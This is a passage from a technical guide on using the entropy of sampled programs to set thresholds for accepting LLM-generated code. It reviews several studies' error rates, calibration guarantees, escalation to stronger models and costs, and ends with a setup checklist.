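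If we know how much time reviews and missed bugs take, we can use the error rate in each band to set the threshold. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and always finds the bug, while a missed bug takes an hour to deal with. Reviewing then saves time on average when the chance of a bug is above 25%. Only the zero-entropy band has an error rate below that, so the threshold should be 0. Raising it to 0.50 would keep the overall error rate at only 19%, but 29% of the added programs would be wrong.

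These estimates are rough. With 12 errors in 62 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 10% to 31%. If we chose the threshold because it did well on the same problems, the estimate is also likely to be too low, so it is better to measure the error rate on a second set of problems.

### When the model's accuracy changes

Let $w$ be the share of all programs that are wrong, $F$ the share of wrong programs that the threshold accepts, and $T$ the share of right programs that it accepts. The error rate among the answers is

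$$\frac{wF}{wF + (1-w)T}$$

In the example, a threshold of 0.50 accepts 30% of the wrong programs and 83% of the right ones. Suppose the model now gets harder problems and solves only 30 out of 100, but the score separates right from wrong programs exactly as well as before, so the AUROC is unchanged. The same threshold accepts 25 right programs and 21 wrong ones, and the error rate among accepted programs rises from 19% to 46%. Lowering the threshold to 0 only reduces it to 38%.

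Changes of this size are realistic. Bouchard and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 91% of their Python problems but only 45% of their SQL problems. They also converted functional entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. On average, this confidence differed from accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points on Python, 7 to 19 on SQL and 16 to 22 on Java, depending on the model. That was better than most of the other scores they tested, but a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such programs are right.

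Changing the number of samples, the temperature or the equivalence judge also requires a new threshold, because each change alters the distribution of the entropy.

### Sharma and David's abstention test

Sharma and David tested a threshold on programs written by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, counting a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests. Most of the programs were wrong, so a rule that rejected everything would have looked accurate. To prevent this, they randomly removed some of the wrong programs. They then split the remaining programs in half, chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this with the halves swapped.

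| Score | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic clusters, length-normalised weights | 81.2% | 0.01% | 17.5% |
| Symbolic clusters, equal weights | 77.8% | 0.01% | 20.3% |
| Probability of the top-ranked program | 36.5% | 26.8% | 37.3% |

A false positive is a wrong program that the threshold accepts, and a false negative is a right one that it rejects. The reported false positive rate of 0.01% is doubtful, because a single false positive among the full benchmark's 831 problems would already be 0.12%. The paper's introduction also gives a different rate, 0.02%. The figures in each row should add up to 100%, but the first two rows add up to 98.7% and 98.1%. Perhaps 0.01 is a fraction that should read 1%, which would bring the totals to 99.7% and 99.1%.

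Even a correct figure would not apply in other settings, because removing wrong programs changes the error rate among the answers. Suppose half of the remaining programs were right and the false-positive rate was 1%. The threshold then accepted 2% of the wrong programs and 65% of the right ones, so 3% of the programs it accepted were wrong. If only one program in ten were right, 22% of the accepted programs would be wrong at the same threshold.

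A near-zero rate also requires that the model almost never makes the same mistakes in all its samples. In Valentin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did make the same mistakes in all its samples on more than a quarter of the tasks with errors.

The comparison with the baseline is also doubtful. Either accepting every program or rejecting every program must be right at least half the time, so a threshold with an accuracy of 36.5% is worse than using no score. The test is reasonable evidence that entropy can separate many correct programs from incorrect ones, although this means rejecting perhaps a third of the correct ones.

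### A guaranteed limit on the error rate

An observed error rate can be low by luck. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, choose the threshold so that a limit on the error rate holds with a stated probability. They call the error rate among the answers the false discovery rate. Their procedure works on a calibration set, a collection of problems with reference solutions:

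1. Run a fuzzer on each reference solution to produce inputs with correct outputs, which serve as tests.
2. Generate a program for each problem, compute its confidence score, and use the tests to label it right or wrong.
3. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted programs, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $k$.
4. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate, and search for the loosest threshold whose limit is within the target.

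The limit is

$$\varepsilon_E + U\!\left(k, m, \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration problems and $U$ is the upper end of a binomial confidence interval. The allowed chance of failure, $\delta$, is divided by the number of thresholds the search may try. The term $\varepsilon_E$ allows for programs that the tests wrongly label as right. If no threshold meets the target, the procedure returns the lowest limit it can guarantee.

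In the invented example, the threshold of 0.50 gave 12 errors in 62 answers. With $\delta$ at 10%, $U$ is about 33%, and allowing 5% for the labels raises the limit to 38%, about twice the observed error rate. With 1,000 problems in the same proportions, $U$ would be about 23%, so a useful guarantee takes hundreds of labelled problems.

The guarantee assumes that future problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems, so it does not protect against the change in accuracy described above. It also applies to the average over all answers, not to any particular one. Jeong and colleagues tolerate a test failure rate of 35%, so they count a program as correct if it passes about 65% of the tests. This made little difference on APPS, a set of Python problems, where 22.7% of the accepted programs failed at least one test and 22.4% counted as wrong under the looser definition.

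Their default score is the average log-probability per token, but the procedure works with any score, so one could use semantic entropy with its sign reversed. A better score would allow more answers within the same limit. For GPT-4o, averaged over 50 random splits of the problems, the results were:

| Problems | Target | Error rate if all answered | Error rate among answers | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
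| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |

Only APPS really tests the method, because GPT-4o met the other targets without rejecting anything. On APPS, meeting the guarantee meant answering about a third of the problems. Accepting the highest-scoring half gave an average error rate of 29.1%, but the rate exceeded 30% in too many splits to meet the guarantee.

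The HumanEval results show the effect of a small calibration set. The set had about 130 problems, and with 27 wrong programs among them, $U$ is about 30%. Adding the 5% allowance puts the limit above the target, so the procedure rejected five problems in six even though the model's real error rate already met the target.

A score that predicts errors poorly can make the target error rate unreachable. The procedure found no threshold that kept the error rate of CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta, within a 30% limit. It did much better with a score that also included the program's results on some held-out tests. With a target of 25%, GPT-3.5-Turbo's error rate on MBPP fell from 49.1% to 14.5%, and the model answered 57.6% of the problems. But that score can't be computed for a new task that has no tests.

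### Returning a program from the largest cluster

Once the samples are clustered, returning a program from the largest cluster instead of the first program generated takes no extra computation. Shi and colleagues' MBR-Exec does this. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and spreads the remaining 60% evenly over six different mistakes, then with many samples the largest cluster will almost certainly be correct. But if one mistake has a probability of 50%, drawing more samples makes it more likely that the largest cluster is wrong.

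*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* combines this choice with a threshold. If the entropy is low enough, the system returns the longest program in the largest cluster. The paper reports how many right programs the threshold accepts when it may accept at most 5% of the wrong ones. From these figures and the reported accuracies, we can work out the share of problems answered and the error rate. (The paper says that the accuracies belong to a 10% limit, but they are only possible with the 5% limit.)

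| Model | Error rate if all answered | One model: answered, error rate | Two models: answered, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 24%, 9.2% | 43%, 5.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30% | 14%, 10.5% | 36%, 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 11% | 36%, 1.6% | 54%, 1.1% |

Adding samples from a second model lets a system accept more answers with fewer errors. This benefit is clearer than the modest improvement in correlation, because results at strict thresholds depend mostly on the programs with the lowest entropy, which include the mistakes that a single model repeats.

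The single-model figures for Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B may not be achievable with any real threshold. Raising the limit on wrong programs accepted from 5% to 10% almost exactly doubles the share of right programs accepted, from 0.18 to 0.36 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.41 to 0.81 for gpt-oss-20B. Interpolation would produce this doubling if accepting only zero-entropy problems already let through more than 10% of the wrong programs. A system would then have to reject some zero-entropy problems at random to stay within the limit.

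A threshold chosen for the first program may not suit a program from the largest cluster, because the two have different error rates. Calibration should therefore use the same selection rule as the final system.

### Spending more on uncertain problems

Entropy can also determine how much computation a problem gets. A simple version draws five samples, stops if they all agree, and otherwise draws more. But a model that produces one behaviour 80% of the time will give five matching samples in about a third of cases, so early agreement is fairly weak evidence.

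The ensemble study instead passes uncertain problems to another model. Its system, Cas, first draws five programs each from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The models may revise their programs using the problem's public tests, and Cas discards those that still fail. It then clusters the rest and computes

$$S = 0.5\,\lambda - 0.5\,\hat u$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of programs that passed the public tests and $\hat u$ is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of clusters. If $S$ is at least 0.3, Cas returns a program from the largest cluster. Otherwise it draws 15 programs from the second model.

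When the cluster probabilities are sample shares, this rule lets Cas accept an answer from either of the first two models only if at least six of that model's ten programs pass the public tests and all the passing programs behave alike. For example, if all ten of the first model's programs pass but only nine agree, $\hat u$ is 0.47 and $S$ is 0.27, so Cas moves on to the second model.

| Second model | Cas: solved, computation | Second model alone: solved, computation |
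|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | 86.1%, 2.47 | 87.7%, 7.03 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 88.7%, 2.27 | 90.6%, 6.15 |

The last column uses S*, an existing method, with 20 samples and up to three rounds of revision. Cas used 63% to 65% less computation and solved about two percentage points fewer problems. That is a good trade for many users, but the public tests contribute to this result, and the comparison does not show how much the entropy contributes.

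### Asking the user to clarify the task

When programs disagree because the prompt is ambiguous, the software should ask the user what they meant instead of doing more computation. Clustering by execution provides a concrete question, because any two clusters give different outputs on at least one input. For the second-largest task, the software could show the user the list [1, 2, 3, 9, 9] and ask whether the answer should be 9, 3 or 2. Each answer matches one of the three clusters, so one reply identifies the intended behaviour.

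If no input separates all the clusters, it makes sense to pick the one whose outputs split the samples most evenly. On [5, 5, 1], seven of the ten programs return 5 and three return 1, so the user's reply removes an average of 0.61 of the 0.90 nats of entropy. On [4, 7, 9, 2], the split is nine to one, and the reply removes only 0.33 on average. The user should also be able to say that none of the outputs is right, since the disagreement may come from the model's mistakes rather than the prompt.

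The experiments on entropy for code mostly avoid ambiguous tasks, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work. Sharma and David leave such tasks to future work. A system could also ask too often, because high entropy on a clear but difficult problem would lead it to ask a question whose answer is already in the prompt.

### Regenerating uncertain programs

Having the model try again seems a natural response to high entropy. Rakasi and colleagues tested this with semantic entropy probes on three small models. If a program's probe score was above a threshold, the model wrote new programs until one scored below it, up to five attempts. If none did, the system returned the attempt with the lowest score. For comparison, another version regenerated until a program passed the tests. The table gives pass@1.

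| Benchmark and model | First program | Regeneration by uncertainty | Regeneration by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

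Regeneration by uncertainty lowered pass@1 in five of the six cases and took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as writing one program. On the 31 HumanEval test problems, the three models solved three, one and one fewer. On the 155 BigCodeBench problems, two models solved five and six fewer, while the third solved nine more. The method did not help in this experiment, but losses this small are weak evidence that it does harm.

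Part of the gain from using tests comes from how the system is scored. It keeps any program that passes the tests, and the same tests appear to determine pass@1, so regeneration cannot lower the score. A fairer comparison would use some of the tests to decide which programs to regenerate and the rest for scoring.

A good uncertainty signal can still fail to improve the code. DeepSeek-Coder's probe distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.88, yet regeneration left one fewer HumanEval problem solved. The invented example shows how this can happen. A threshold of 0.50 flags 38 programs, of which 28 are wrong, so the signal is useful. But the flagged problems are ones the model tends to get wrong. If a new attempt is right 20% of the time, regenerating all 38 gives about eight correct programs, fewer than the ten that were correct before.

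Choosing the attempt with the lowest probe score does not solve this. Semantic entropy is measured per prompt, so it is the same for every attempt, and a lower score on a new program may be mostly noise. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when to run resource-intensive tests, but leave evaluating that idea to future work.

They also tried switching to choosing tokens more carefully when a probe indicated high uncertainty before the model began writing the program. This lowered pass@1 in four of six cases. They suspect that the token-entropy thresholds, which came from another dataset, did not suit the new problems.

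### What it costs

Sampling usually takes more compute than any other step. In most of Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the AUROC with five extra samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten. Five extra samples also need at most 15 judge calls per problem, so five are enough for most purposes. The Python results improved quickly up to four samples and then levelled off.

For Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, generating one program cost about $0.009, generating ten extra samples cost $0.073, and judging them cost $0.005 to $0.025. A thousand problems would cost about $9 without an uncertainty score, $87 to $107 with ten extra samples, and roughly $50 with five. If a very cheap model generates the programs, a cheaper judge may be the better choice.

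Running the code avoids the judge's fees but takes computing time and engineering work. The runs can take only a few seconds per problem, but someone has to build the sandbox, install the software libraries and describe the valid inputs. Most of this work is done only once, so it matters less when there are many similar tasks. The samples don't depend on one another, so generating them in parallel avoids most of the delay.

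If even five samples are too many, Bouchard and colleagues recommend the certainty at the least certain token of a single program.

### A checklist for setting this up

1. If good tests exist and the code can run safely, run the tests and reject programs that fail. Use entropy for tasks without tests, or as a second check where the tests are thin.
2. Collect labelled problems that resemble the real tasks, preferably several hundred, and measure how many the model solves. If it fails most of them, switch to a better model before filtering its output.
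3. Draw five extra samples per problem. Cluster them by execution if possible and with a language model if not, and check some of the clusters by hand.
4. Choose the threshold on half of the labelled problems, using the costs of a review and of a missed bug. Measure the share answered and the error rate on the other half.
5. Decide what happens above the threshold: a review, a stronger model or a question to the user. Don't simply regenerate the program unless there are tests to check the new one.
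6. Regularly test or review some of the accepted programs, including those with zero entropy, to catch mistakes that all the samples share.
7. Repeat the calibration whenever the model, prompt, sampling settings, judge or mix of tasks changes.
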